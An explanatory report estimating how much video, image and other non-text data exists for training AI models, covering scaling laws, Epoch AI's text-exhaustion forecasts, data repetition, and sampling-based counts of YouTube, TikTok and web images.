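# How much video, image and sensor data exists for training AI models

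## Why the supply of non-text data matters

Developers have trained large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly on text that people wrote and put on the web. This text is finite, and forecasters expect the largest training runs to need all of it within this decade or soon after. Researchers and companies often name video, images, audio and sensor recordings as the next source. This data could postpone the shortage by months or by many years, depending on how much of it exists and how much of that a model can usefully learn from.

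### Tokens, compute and data

A language model processes its input as tokens, which are units produced by a program called a tokenizer. In English text, one token is about 0.8 of a word. Images, video and sound have their own tokenizers, so the size of a video archive can be compared with that of a library, though researchers disagree widely about the conversion rate.

Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, uses more human-made data than any other stage. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error. This happens trillions of times. The average error is called the loss, and models with a lower loss generally perform better on practical tasks.

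The computation needed to train a model follows the rule C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes. Each parameter requires about six operations per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A developer with a fixed budget C therefore has to choose between a larger model and more data.

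Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the resulting losses with the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because text is never wholly predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. A very large model trained on a small dataset still has a large third term, which is why bigger training runs need more data as well as more chips. Three separate ways of estimating the best split gave nearly the same result, which was that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. The team then built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion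 tokens, on the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a large range of tasks.

The usual rule of thumb for compute-optimal training comes from Chinchilla and is 20 training tokens per model parameter, or D = 20N. Combining this with the formula for training compute, C = 6ND, gives D = √(20C/6). The data needed therefore grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute needs ten times the tokens.

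The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is only approximate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an empirical calibration rather than a direct result of the fitted formula, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites evidence that the best ratio is lower when the data is better. Developers also exceed it on purpose, because a smaller model trained on more data costs less to run once it has users. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter. This practice, called overtraining, uses up the supply of data sooner.

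### When the text runs out

The standard forecast comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) compared the text available on the web with the growth of training datasets.

Villalobos and colleagues began with the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. They used the number of results Google reported for 100 words of known frequency to estimate that its index held about 250 billion pages, with a 95% range from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. They simulated the uncertainty in each number and got a median of 510 trillion tokens (510T), with a range from 130T to 2,100T. This is a raw stock, meaning all the data of a kind that exists at a given date, before anyone removes any of it.

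Much of that text is spam, boilerplate or otherwise useless, but developers can train on the good part more than once. The effective stock is the text that remains after removing unfit data, multiplied by the value of repeating it. Villalobos and colleagues judged that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is fit for training, and that repetition makes it worth three to five times its size. Applying the middle of those ranges to 510T gives just under 400T, which matches the effective stock shown in the paper's charts. Epoch AI's summary of the same work gives 300T, with a 90% interval from 100T to 1,000T, so the difference between the two figures is small compared with the uncertainty.

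The demand estimate averages two projections. One extends the historical growth of training datasets, a factor of 2.4 per year, from a starting point of about 10 trillion tokens. The other calculates dataset size from projected compute using D = √(20C/6), where D is the number of tokens and C is training compute in FLOP. Under the combined projection, developers would use the full stock of text between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval), with a median of 2028 and a training run of about 5×10²⁸ FLOP. If developers overtrain by a factor of five, the median date moves to 2027.

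The time left on such a forecast is the data runway, the number of years before the largest training runs need more data than the effective stock holds. If S is the effective stock, D₀ the largest dataset in use today and g the factor by which datasets grow each year, then, leaving aside growth in the stock itself,

$$\text{runway} = \frac{\ln(S/D_0)}{\ln g}$$

A new source of data would only delay the bottleneck, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the stock. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, doubling the entire stock adds less than ten months. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that adding the text on closed social platforms and in private messages would postpone the bottleneck by only about a year and a half, even if it brought the total to 3,000T.

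This forecast revised one from 2022, when Epoch AI expected high-quality text to run out in about 2024. Two findings moved the date later. Carefully filtered web pages trained models better than curated collections of books and papers, which increased the supply of good text about fivefold, and repeating text in training did little harm, which increased it by a further factor of two to five. The effective stock grew without any new text because it depends partly on training technique, and estimates for video can change for the same reason.

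The projection has held up reasonably well since. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, still puts the stock at 100T to 1,000T and says training runs could exhaust it before 2030. None of the items dated April to November 2026 on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page revises that estimate. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute at which the forecast has the stock running out. It estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year, and at that pace a 100-fold increase takes just under three years. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, training runs would exhaust the stock in mid-2028, the same year as the original median.

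Dataset sizes suggest an earlier date. The compute-optimal rule gives about 41T tokens for a run the size of Grok 4, and Epoch AI's table lists 30T for Meta's Llama 4 and 36T for Alibaba's Qwen3, both from April 2025. The table also lists 150T for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but, without explanation, only 23T for the smaller gpt-oss model released the same day, so the 150T figure is a poor basis for a trend. Growing from 36T to 300T takes about 2.4 years at the old rate of 2.4 times a year, or about 1.6 years at the 3.7 times a year that Epoch AI now reports for language datasets. At those rates, text would run out between the end of 2026 and the autumn of 2027. This is a rough cross-check at best, because the table stops in August 2025 and *AI in 2030* gives a growth rate of 2.7 rather than 3.7.

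Two developments could make the date matter less. First, developers now spend more of their compute on reasoning training, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and produces most of its own training text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 model generated trillions of tokens at this stage from only tens of millions of human-made ones. Compute spent this way uses up human text more slowly than the Chinchilla rule implies. Second, developers could keep enlarging models on a fixed dataset. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this could bring gains equivalent to as much as a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training, but it would take 100 to 1,000 times the compute, and progress would then level off. Waiting for people to write more is the least promising course, because web data grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially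 (*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, 2025).

Epoch AI has reached two different conclusions about non-text data. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought the web had too little image and video data to prevent a bottleneck. A year later, *AI in 2030* suggested that images and video might increase the public stock of data tenfold or more. The earlier estimate counted an image or a second of video as about 30 text tokens, while the later one used current tokenizers, which often produce hundreds of tokens per image.

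### What repetition adds

Developers trained most early large language models for a single epoch, meaning one full pass over the dataset. How many more passes they can make affects every estimate of an effective stock.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. Up to four epochs made almost no difference. Their 8.7-billion-parameter model, trained four times over 44 billion tokens, finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. They summed up the decline in value as

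$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh data that would train the model equally well. They estimated R\* at about 15. At that value, training for four epochs is equivalent to having 3.7 times as much unique data, and training for sixteen is equivalent to having about 10.5 times as much. More repetition cannot raise the multiplier above 16. Villalobos and colleagues took their multiplier from this study but capped it at five, because approaching the limit would waste enormous amounts of compute.

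*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) supports that caution. It compared each repeated run with real runs on fresh data, whereas earlier studies often inferred the comparison from a fitted curve. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, so the first repeat is almost as useful as new data. After that, the value fell faster than the 2023 formula predicts. At up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four to five epochs; at 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten. With repeats at half value, five epochs are equivalent to three times the unique data, compared with 4.5 times under the older formula, and ten epochs are equivalent to 5.5 times. The multiplier of three to five therefore still looks sensible, with the upper end applying to heavily overtrained models.

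Repeating data can also make a model worse, which the 2023 formula cannot represent. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also warns that extra epochs can hurt through overfitting, where a model memorises its examples instead of learning what they have in common. In Chai and Xiong's runs with a fixed dataset, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. It barely changed when the data grew along with the model.

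All of these models are tiny by current standards, and their results also depend on training settings. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that earlier recommendations were suboptimal because they kept those settings fixed across model sizes, so better-tuned runs may get more out of the same data. Chai and Xiong also found that more predictable (lower-entropy) text lost value faster when repeated. They tested only text, but consecutive video frames are highly predictable from one another, so video may well tolerate fewer epochs than prose.

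### From recordings to usable tokens

The effective stock of any kind of data is a product of five factors:

**effective stock = amount recorded × text tokens per unit × yield × share that may be used × useful repetitions**

The amount recorded is the raw total, counted in pages, images, or hours of video. Text tokens per unit is the number of text tokens judged to carry as much information as one image or one second of video. Yield is the share left after developers remove copies and poor material. The next factor accounts for legal and contractual limits, and the last is a multiplier for training on the same data over repeated epochs.

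The text forecast has the same form. About 250 billion pages at 1,750 tokens each, with a 20% yield and a multiplier of 3.9 for repetition, give about 340 trillion tokens. This leaves out the fourth factor, permission, because Villalobos and colleagues counted all public text, including text on sites that refuse permission. That simplification may be tolerable for text, but it could change an estimate for video considerably, because most public video is on a few platforms with their own terms of use.

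When an estimate is the product of several factors, their errors multiply. Each of the five factors here might be off threefold in either direction. The result is then uncertain by a factor of about 12 if the errors are independent, and by a factor of 243 if they are all in the same direction. Published totals for non-text data can therefore differ tenfold without anyone having made a serious mistake.

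A large stock of data, even if accurately estimated, does not guarantee better models, because the data also has to teach what developers want their models to learn. Astronomy and genomics are the most extreme examples. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that these fields hold about 10¹⁸ tokens at face value, a thousand times the stock of text, images and video. They left this data out of their forecast because it is noisy and extremely repetitive, and nobody knows how much it would help a language model. The tenfold figure in *AI in 2030* similarly holds only if training on images and video improves valuable capabilities by a corresponding amount.

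Training on one kind of data can improve performance on another, an effect called transfer. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into English training text effectively doubled the supply of tokens, even though they tested the models only on natural-language tasks. Code is a favourable case for transfer because, unlike footage from a car's camera, it is written in characters, uses the same tokenizer as prose, and contains many English names and comments.

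## How much public video exists

YouTube is the obvious place to start, because it has collected public video since 2005 and outside researchers have found ways to measure it. Its owner, Google, publishes only an occasional round number. The raw total in seconds is the number of videos multiplied by their mean length, and researchers know the number of videos considerably better than the mean length.

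### Counting YouTube by guessing addresses

Every YouTube video has an 11-character identifier at the end of its web address. Each of the first ten characters can take 64 values (letters, digits, the hyphen and the underscore) and the last can take 16, which makes 64¹⁰ × 16 = 2⁶⁴ possible identifiers, or about 18.4 quintillion in the usual sense of 10¹⁸. YouTube uses only a tiny fraction of them. If it scatters videos evenly across the whole space, the share of random guesses that hit a video equals the share of identifiers in use, so

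$$N = 2^{64} \times \frac{h}{g}$$

where N is the number of videos on the site, g is the number of identifiers tested and h is the number of videos found.

McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dialing for Videos*, used this relation to draw a random sample of YouTube videos and estimate the site's size. Testing identifiers one at a time would have taken far too long, so they used YouTube's search engine, which ignores capitalization. A search for ten random letters plus one valid final character therefore tests 2¹⁰, or 1,024, identifiers at once. Between October and December 2022, their program generated 18.3 billion of these strings, covering 18.7 trillion identifiers, and found 10,016 videos, or one per 1.87 billion identifiers. Dividing 2⁶⁴ by 1.87 billion gives an estimate of 9.9 billion videos.

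This figure is based on a count of 10,016, which has a standard error of about 1%, so chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 2%. Incomplete coverage matters more, because the method finds only videos that the search engine can return. It misses private videos and also unlisted ones, which anyone with the link can watch.

The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023), a summary by one of the researchers, explains that a slightly different method in the team's paper gives a higher total, more than 13 billion videos, and that the original data was by then nearly a year old. In *How big is YouTube?*, Zuckerman (2023) put the total at 13.325 billion in December 2023 and estimated that people had posted over 4 billion of those videos that year.

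These later counts come from a faster technique called random prefix sampling, which the team checked against its original sample. The search engine treats a hyphen in an identifier as a break, so a search for the characters before the hyphen returns videos whose identifiers begin with those characters. With five random letters, ignoring case, each letter matches one identifier in 32 and the hyphen matches one in 64, so the whole pattern matches one in about 2.1 billion (2³¹). If YouTube holds 14.8 billion public videos, such a search should return about seven of them. The older method needed tens of thousands of requests to find one.

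*TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) describes TubeStats, the team's public dashboard built on this technique. The dashboard shows yearly uploads, the cumulative total, and the distribution of lengths, languages and views. Collecting a new sample takes a few hours, but the one shown in the paper still dates from June 2024, when the total had reached nearly 15 billion videos according to *One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025). YouTube has since become quicker to block automated queries, which Zheng and colleagues attribute at least partly to companies scraping the site for AI training data. YouTube has also changed how it delivers video, and the tool the team uses to download audio and metadata no longer works reliably.

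A separate census, *TubeCensus* (2026), collected the identifiers of 106 million channels and counted the videos on 34,000 of them in October 2025. It sorted channels into 17 groups by how often they appeared in its archived web captures, sampled 2,000 from each, and weighted the groups to get a mean of 46.3 videos per channel. This comes to between 4.4 and 5.3 billion videos, or 30% to 36% of the mid-2024 total. Because the list of channels is incomplete, this figure is a minimum and only a limited check on that total. It would also be consistent with a total of 29 billion.

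| Date | Videos | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | 9.9 billion | Public videos, from random guesses |
| December 2023 | 13.3 billion | Public videos, from the team's updated sample |
| June 2024 | 14.8 billion | Public videos, from the team's updated sample |
| April 2025 | Over 20 billion | "Uploaded videos", according to YouTube |
| December 2025 | 29 billion | Estimate by the research firm Omdia |

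### From videos to seconds

The videos in the 2022 sample had a mean length of 615 seconds, just over ten minutes. Most were much shorter, with 38% lasting a minute or less and 82% ten minutes or less. A few long recordings, fewer than 400 videos or 3.9% of the sample, ran for an hour or more and raised the mean. They contribute at least 140 of the 615 seconds, which is nearly a quarter of the estimated footage, and probably much more. A sample of ten thousand videos is large enough to estimate how many videos exist, but it gives a less precise estimate of their total running time.

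The typical upload has become shorter since then. TechSpot's report on the team's findings and the mid-2024 total gives a median length of 64 seconds, with over a third of videos shorter than 33 seconds. The total amount of video depends on the mean length rather than the median.

About 14 billion videos with a mean length of 615 seconds add up to 8.6 trillion seconds. Omdia reached almost the same total with about twice as many videos. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) gives Omdia's figures as 29 billion videos and 280,000 years of footage, and Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026) dates the count to 30 December 2025. Omdia's total is about 8.8 trillion seconds, or an average of 305 seconds per video.

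Short videos alone don't seem to explain why the two totals are so close. YouTube introduced Shorts, its format for brief vertical videos, in 2020, and Omdia says they now make up over 90% of new uploads. IBC notes that a Short can last up to three minutes. But the two totals leave only 0.2 trillion seconds for 15 billion additional videos, or 15 seconds each. Even if every Short had zero length, the other tenth of uploads would average only two and a half minutes, which is implausibly low.

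The 615-second average is much of the problem, because it describes YouTube at the end of 2022 and shouldn't be applied to a larger, more recent library. McGrady and colleagues later sampled nearly 250,000 random videos, mostly in 2023, and measured four languages separately. The mean length was 635 seconds in English, 591 in Spanish, 619 in Russian and only 196 in Hindi, where Shorts made up 58% of the sample. More than half of all Hindi videos were uploaded in 2023. The researchers suspect that India's 2020 ban on TikTok sent TikTok users to YouTube.

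Weighting these means by each language's share of YouTube gives an average of about 540 seconds, so the 14.8 billion videos of June 2024 would total 8.0 trillion seconds. Omdia's total then leaves 0.8 trillion seconds for the next 14 billion videos, or about a minute each. If nine in ten of these are half-minute Shorts, the rest average a little over five minutes. This is possible, but the English sample implies that videos other than Shorts average around 14 minutes. At that length, the new uploads would add about 1.6 trillion seconds, for a total of 9.6 trillion.

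So short videos can explain most of the near-equality, leaving a difference of about 10% that could have several causes. The language samples include only videos in which software could confidently identify the spoken language, and videos without clear speech may well be shorter. People also delete old videos. Advanced Television reports Omdia's results without its method, so it's unclear whether Omdia counted unlisted videos or how it measured length. The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but it could be luck because each depends on an uncertain mean.

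### Checking against upload rates

YouTube's statements about uploads provide another check, as long as figures from different years aren't mixed. The best-known statement is that users upload over 500 hours of video per minute. The figure is old, and ATL FM News repeats it without a date. At 500 hours a minute, uploads total 720,000 hours a day, or about 0.95 trillion seconds a year.

More recently, in April 2025, YouTube reported an average of over 20 million uploads a day and a total of over 20 billion videos. It first announced a total of 20 trillion, according to a correction by Tubefilter (2025), so any estimate based on that number would be a thousand times too high. YouTube's press page still gave over 20 million uploads a day in 2026. Combined with 500 hours uploaded a minute, this implies a mean of 130 seconds per upload, close to the mean of about 110 seconds expected if 90% of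 uploads were Shorts. The match means little, because the 500-hour figure is much older than the upload count and both are minimums.

The random samples suggest that 500 hours a minute was already too low in 2023. Videos uploaded that year had mean lengths of about 460 seconds in English and Spanish, 373 in Russian and 145 in Hindi, so the overall mean was probably between 350 and 390 seconds. Four billion such videos total 1.4 to 1.6 trillion seconds, or 740 to 820 hours uploaded a minute. This counts only public videos that were still online when the researchers took their sample.

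Omdia's figure of 29 billion videos at the end of December 2025 may be consistent with the "over 20 billion" reported for late April. Growth from exactly 20 billion would require 36 million uploads a day, which looks high. However, a garbled sentence in Advanced Television's article dates "25 per cent of all 2025 YouTube videos" to the first ten months of the year. If Omdia meant a quarter of all videos on YouTube, that is 7.25 billion in ten months, or 24 million a day. The April total would then have been nearer 23 billion.

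YouTube therefore held an estimated 8.8 trillion to 10 trillion seconds of video at the end of 2025. The lower figure is from Omdia, and the higher one, which is approximate, assumes that the mid-2024 stock of 8.0 trillion seconds kept growing at the 2023 rate. The range is narrow given that nobody outside Google can inspect the library. The number of videos doubled between the mid-2024 and end-2025 counts, but the total footage grew by perhaps 10% to 25%.

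### A complete hour of TikTok

TikTok's identifiers have more structure than YouTube's. Steel, Schirmer and colleagues (2025), in *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, used that structure to collect nearly everything that people posted in one hour. Each identifier is a 64-bit number. The first 32 bits record the second in which the user created the post, and the next ten record the millisecond. That leaves 22 bits, or 4.2 million possible endings per millisecond. The researchers studied 225,000 known videos from several countries and found that TikTok uses only a few of these endings, apparently because the endings identify the type of item and the machine that handled it. They therefore tried only 504 endings per millisecond. Covering the hour took about 1.8 billion requests, which they sent from a cluster of small, cheap Raspberry Pi computers.

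To estimate how much they might have missed, they used the Good-Turing estimator, which infers how often unseen patterns will turn up from the number of patterns seen only once. The estimated coverage was above 99%, and checks with hashtags from India, Japan, Australia and Russia gave similar results.

For the hour from 5 to 6 pm UTC on 10 April 2024, the researchers retrieved 5.16 million posts that were still available. TikTok's server returned different error messages for posts that had once existed and posts that never had, so the researchers could also count those that were no longer available, which brought the total to 12.04 million. To estimate a full day, they collected posts from the 42nd minute of each of the 24 hours and scaled up the count, correcting for that minute being slightly quieter than average. This gave 269.3 million posts a day, an estimate that Steel and colleagues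 kept in the journal version of January 2026.

An earlier version of the study gave 117 million posts a day, most likely because it counted only posts that were still available. The 24 sampled minutes contain 1.88 million of these, which scale to about 116 million a day.

Collection began two months after the posts went up and took five months, and by then fewer than half were accessible. Users had deleted about 23% and made another 23% private, though some of the "private" posts may have been scheduled ones that weren't public yet. TikTok was still reviewing about 7%. An outside developer who collects videos months later can get 116 million of a day's posts, while TikTok itself, or someone who collects continuously, could get more.

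Posts averaged 20.4 seconds in the full-day sample and 20.7 in the single hour. Multiplying by all 269.3 million posts gives the study's figure of about 176 years of video a day, or 2.0 trillion seconds a year. Only 0.86 trillion seconds of the yearly total would still be visible months later.

TikTok users can also post sets of photos, which the study doesn't separate from videos. If TikTok records photo posts as having zero length, the mean length already accounts for them and the yearly total needs no correction. If the mean covers only posts with a duration, multiplying it by the number of all posts overstates the total. The corrected visible total would then be 0.77 trillion seconds if photos were 10% of posts, or 0.69 trillion if they were 20%. Photo posts with a soundtrack could add a further error if the length of the music was recorded as video length. The correction for photos is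 probably modest compared with the effect of the 57% of posts that were no longer accessible.

The videos that people watch are somewhat longer than those they post. *SILC* (2026) obtained details of 2.65 million videos from viewing histories donated by 100 TikTok users. The median length was 23 seconds and a quarter ran for a minute or more, so the mean is above the 20 seconds found for posts. Multiplying the number of posts by the average length of watched videos would therefore overestimate the total.

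The total number of videos on TikTok is much less certain than the number added each day. In *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2024) found that over 55% of the videos returned by TikTok's official data service for researchers came from Saturdays, and that some days of the month were missing altogether. They put the number of videos posted on TikTok at tens of billions, citing the company's transparency report. That seems low, or at least imprecise, since posts that stay visible accumulate at about 42 billion a year.

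TokStats, the sister project of TubeStats, could determine the size of TikTok's library. It picks random seconds from TikTok's whole history and tests tens of thousands of possible identifiers for each, whereas Steel and colleagues covered a single day. The process takes months, and Zheng and colleagues had only a partial sample in January 2026. They planned a public release by September, but their paper gives no total. For now, a reasonable guess is that TikTok's visible library equals two to five years of posting at the April 2024 rate, or 1.7 to 4.3 trillion seconds.

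### Two shortcuts for the rest of the internet

Estimates of all online video often extrapolate from YouTube. Assuming that YouTube holds nearly all of it gives too low a total, because TikTok alone probably adds between 17% and 50% to YouTube's accumulated footage. The two platforms are close to equal in new material. At the April 2024 rate, TikTok users post 2.0 trillion seconds of video a year before deletions, compared with roughly 1 to 1.5 trillion for YouTube. The assumption was more reasonable ten years ago, before short video became popular, and it becomes less accurate every year.

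The other shortcut is to assume that YouTube's share of all video equals its share of web traffic, about 7%. Dividing YouTube's 8.8 trillion seconds by 0.07 gives a total of 126 trillion seconds. But traffic measures how much data people download, which depends on how often they watch each video and at what resolution. It has very little to do with how many different videos a site stores. A streaming service with only a few thousand films can generate a lot of traffic if they are popular.

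Traffic is a poor guide to how much video exists. According to Omdia, the most-watched 1% of YouTube videos account for 91% of viewing time, so deleting the other 99% would remove almost the entire library but cut YouTube's traffic by only about 9%. The remaining 93% of web traffic is also not all video. The calculation therefore doesn't support the 126 trillion figure, although the figure could be right by coincidence.

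Direct counts would be better, but few exist. When Edelson, Haugen and McCoy wanted to compare X with other platforms in 2025, they used the YouTube sample and wrote that they knew of no published analysis of a random sample from anywhere else. The existing counts leave out Instagram and Facebook, which both carry large amounts of short video. They also leave out most video from China, where TikTok isn't officially available and people use its sister app Douyin and rivals such as Kuaishou and Bilibili.

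Livestreams and professional archives are easier to bound. A livestream adds to the stock only if somebody keeps the recording, and YouTube's totals already include the public recordings on its own site. A million two-hour films would add only 7 billion seconds, less than a thousandth of YouTube's total. A thousand television channels recorded around the clock for thirty years would add 0.95 trillion seconds, about a tenth of YouTube's total, although much of it would be repeats and most broadcasters don't put their archives online. Private footage, such as security camera and phone recordings, is a separate stock.

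### A range for public video

| Source | Low (trillion seconds) | High (trillion seconds) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 8.8 | 10 | Omdia's total; the mid-2024 stock plus growth at the 2023 rate |
| TikTok | 1.7 | 4.3 | Two or five years of posts that stay visible |
| Instagram, Facebook and two large Chinese platforms | 0 | 17 | Nothing; or four libraries, each as large as the high estimate for TikTok |
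| Total | 10.5 | 31 | |

The low total includes only platforms that somebody has measured. It is almost certainly too small, because it leaves out the video on Instagram, Facebook and the Chinese services. The high total assumes that each of four unmeasured platforms has as much footage as TikTok might have. This assumption is not based on any count, and the footage it adds makes up more than half of the high total. The true figure could be higher still if Facebook's older and longer videos add up to more than expected, or if smaller sites together hold a great deal. A random sample of Instagram or Douyin would narrow the range far more than another count of YouTube.

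All of these numbers are for the raw stock, which includes copies of the same clip on different platforms and AI-generated videos. AI-generated videos were at least 0.5% of TikTok posts in Steel and colleagues' sample, and Omdia names them as one cause of YouTube's recent growth. A defensible range for public video at the end of 2025 is 10 to 30 trillion seconds, or roughly 300,000 to 950,000 years of footage.

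## How many images and how much audio exist

The usual estimate is that 10 trillion images exist, which would be about the same as the number of seconds of video on YouTube. This is ten times the number of photographs people take in a year, so it includes photographs that were never shared from a phone. A developer using a crawler, a program that follows links and downloads what it finds, can reach only a small fraction of these images.

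### Where the 10 trillion comes from

In a 2024 analysis of the limits to AI scaling, Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds close to 10 trillion images, reasoning that people capture about a trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues wrote of "a couple trillion" pictures a year for ten years, which would total closer to 20 trillion. But their table lists images at 300 trillion tokens, which is also 10 trillion images at their rate of 30 tokens per image. Both estimates cite a 2021 forecast by Ed Lee of Rise Above Research, a photography market research firm.

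In the 2020 edition of its forecast, Rise Above Research estimated that people would take 1.13 trillion photos that year, after an 18% drop during the pandemic, and 1.35 trillion in 2021 (Imaging Insider, *Rise Above Research Estimates that 1.13 Trillion Photos Will Still be Taken*). In the 2023 edition, it estimated 1.6 trillion for that year, up 7.5% on 2022 (The Dead Pixels Society, *Rise Above Research estimates 1.6 trillion photos will be taken in 2023*). In the 2025 edition, it forecast more than 2.5 trillion a year by 2029 (The Dead Pixels Society, *Rise Above Research estimates more than 2.5 trillion images will be taken*).

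Interpolating linearly between the last two figures gives about 1.9 trillion photographs for 2025, which brings the total for 2020 to 2025 to 9.2 trillion. If 2016 to 2019 averaged 1.2 trillion a year, which is a guess, the ten-year total is about 14 trillion.

People delete many of the pictures they take, so the number saved is a better measure of the stock. Rise Above Research estimates this number separately. The 2021 edition of its estimates, which is the source of the 10 trillion figure, projected that stored photos would grow from just under 7 trillion in 2020 to nearly 10 trillion in 2023, as Pantic reported for the photo-software company Mylio. The 2023 edition also gave close to 10 trillion, counting photos on handsets, in cloud storage and on other media, and the 2025 edition gives over 12 trillion. The saved total grew by roughly 2 trillion in those two years, while people took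 about 3.7 trillion new pictures. Epoch AI's figure was about right for photos in storage when it was published, although Epoch calculated it by adding up photos taken.

These are all market forecasts, and other forecasts differ a lot. The consultancy Deloitte predicted that people would share more than 1.875 trillion photos in 2016, which is more than Rise Above Research thinks people took in 2023, though a photo sent to three groups may count as three shares. The technology analyst Evans wrote in *How many pictures?* that there was no solid data on how many photos people take without sharing them, and that the number taken could be two to ten times the number shared.

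The website Photutorial gives higher totals than Rise Above Research, with 2.1 trillion photos taken in 2025 and 14.3 trillion in existence, according to PetaPixel's *The Number of Photos Taken in 2025* (2025). I'm wary of treating these totals as independent confirmation.

 

Its figure of 5.3 billion photos a day fits the 2024 total, not the 2025 total. byThom's *The Numbers Don't Add Up* found that an earlier version gave 1.2 trillion photos for 2021, while one of that version's sources gave 1.12 trillion.

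The best evidence from a company's own records comes from Google, which reported in May 2025 that Google Photos stored over 9 trillion photos and videos. It had more than 1.5 billion monthly users, which works out to about 6,000 items each. The 9 trillion is three quarters of the 12 trillion that Rise Above Research estimates for the whole world, which seems a lot for one service. Either the world estimate is too low, or Google and Rise Above Research count backup copies differently. The private stock could well be larger than 12 trillion, but nearly all of it is in personal accounts.

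### Images on the open web

Most large image datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected web pages since 2008. *LAION-5B* (2022) searched the archive's records for image links with alt-text, the short description that a website attaches to a picture for people who can't see it. It downloaded the images and discarded tiny files, very short descriptions, and pairs whose text matched the picture poorly, which left about 5 billion pairs. Because this is the number after filtering, it gives little idea of how many images the web holds.

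For *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) extracted every image link with alt-text from the Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022. After removing duplicate link-text pairs, they had about 88 billion. They tried to download about 40 billion of these and got 16.8 billion, or 42%. At that rate, the full list would have yielded about 37 billion images. They then removed explicit material and images that overlapped with their tests, and released 12.8 billion pairs as CommonPool, the largest public image-text dataset at the time.

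CommonPool contains links and descriptions but no images, so each user has to download the images from the links, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out. Some of the links will have stopped working by the time a user tries them. Villalobos and colleagues cite studies in which 2% to 16% of web links break each year, which would leave 50% to 92% working after four years.

Downloading DataComp images can be slow. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that one part of its crawl had processed 372 million of 941 million target links by early April 2026. The DataComp part of its corpus covers 325.5 million unique addresses, about a fortieth of CommonPool. Much of that gap reflects the choice of a smaller target, so it doesn't measure how many images have vanished.

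Google can draw on its own crawl of the web. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) describe a private dataset of 100 billion image-text pairs, ten times larger than any reported before. They removed harmful images, personal information and overlaps with test sets, but applied no quality filter. The round number suggests that they stopped at a target rather than running out of images, so Google could probably collect more.

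On standard tests built around Western content, models trained on 100 billion image-text pairs did about as well as models trained repeatedly on 10 billion. The larger dataset did help with less familiar material. On one test of recognising where household photographs came from, it raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% with the same amount of computation.

The size of image search indexes is another check on how many images exist. Google Images indexed 250 million pictures at its launch in 2001 and over 10 billion by 2010, according to GlyphSignal's *Google Images*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Photutorial puts its current index at 136 billion. TinEye, a search engine that finds copies of a picture, had indexed about 79 billion images as of 2026, according to Archivarix.

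The DataComp count can also be scaled up to the whole indexed web. Villalobos and colleagues give about 75 billion unique addresses for Common Crawl and 250 billion pages for Google's index. If the other pages have as many image links on average, the 88 billion links become about 290 billion. At a 42% download success rate, those links would yield some 120 billion images.

These estimates all fall between 80 and 140 billion images. Their agreement is reassuring, though they count slightly different things. A shop's product photo may appear at hundreds of addresses, and the DataComp figures leave out images without alt-text. If crawlers can reach about 100 billion images, then for each one, people took about 140 photographs over the past decade and have about 120 in storage. Since many web images are logos, drawings or diagrams, probably well under 1% of all photographs are on the open web.

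### Social media and stock libraries

The open web doesn't include most pictures on social media. TinEye doesn't usually index images from Facebook, Instagram or Twitter because, it says, most social media sites prohibit it. Anyone with an account can still see many of these posts.

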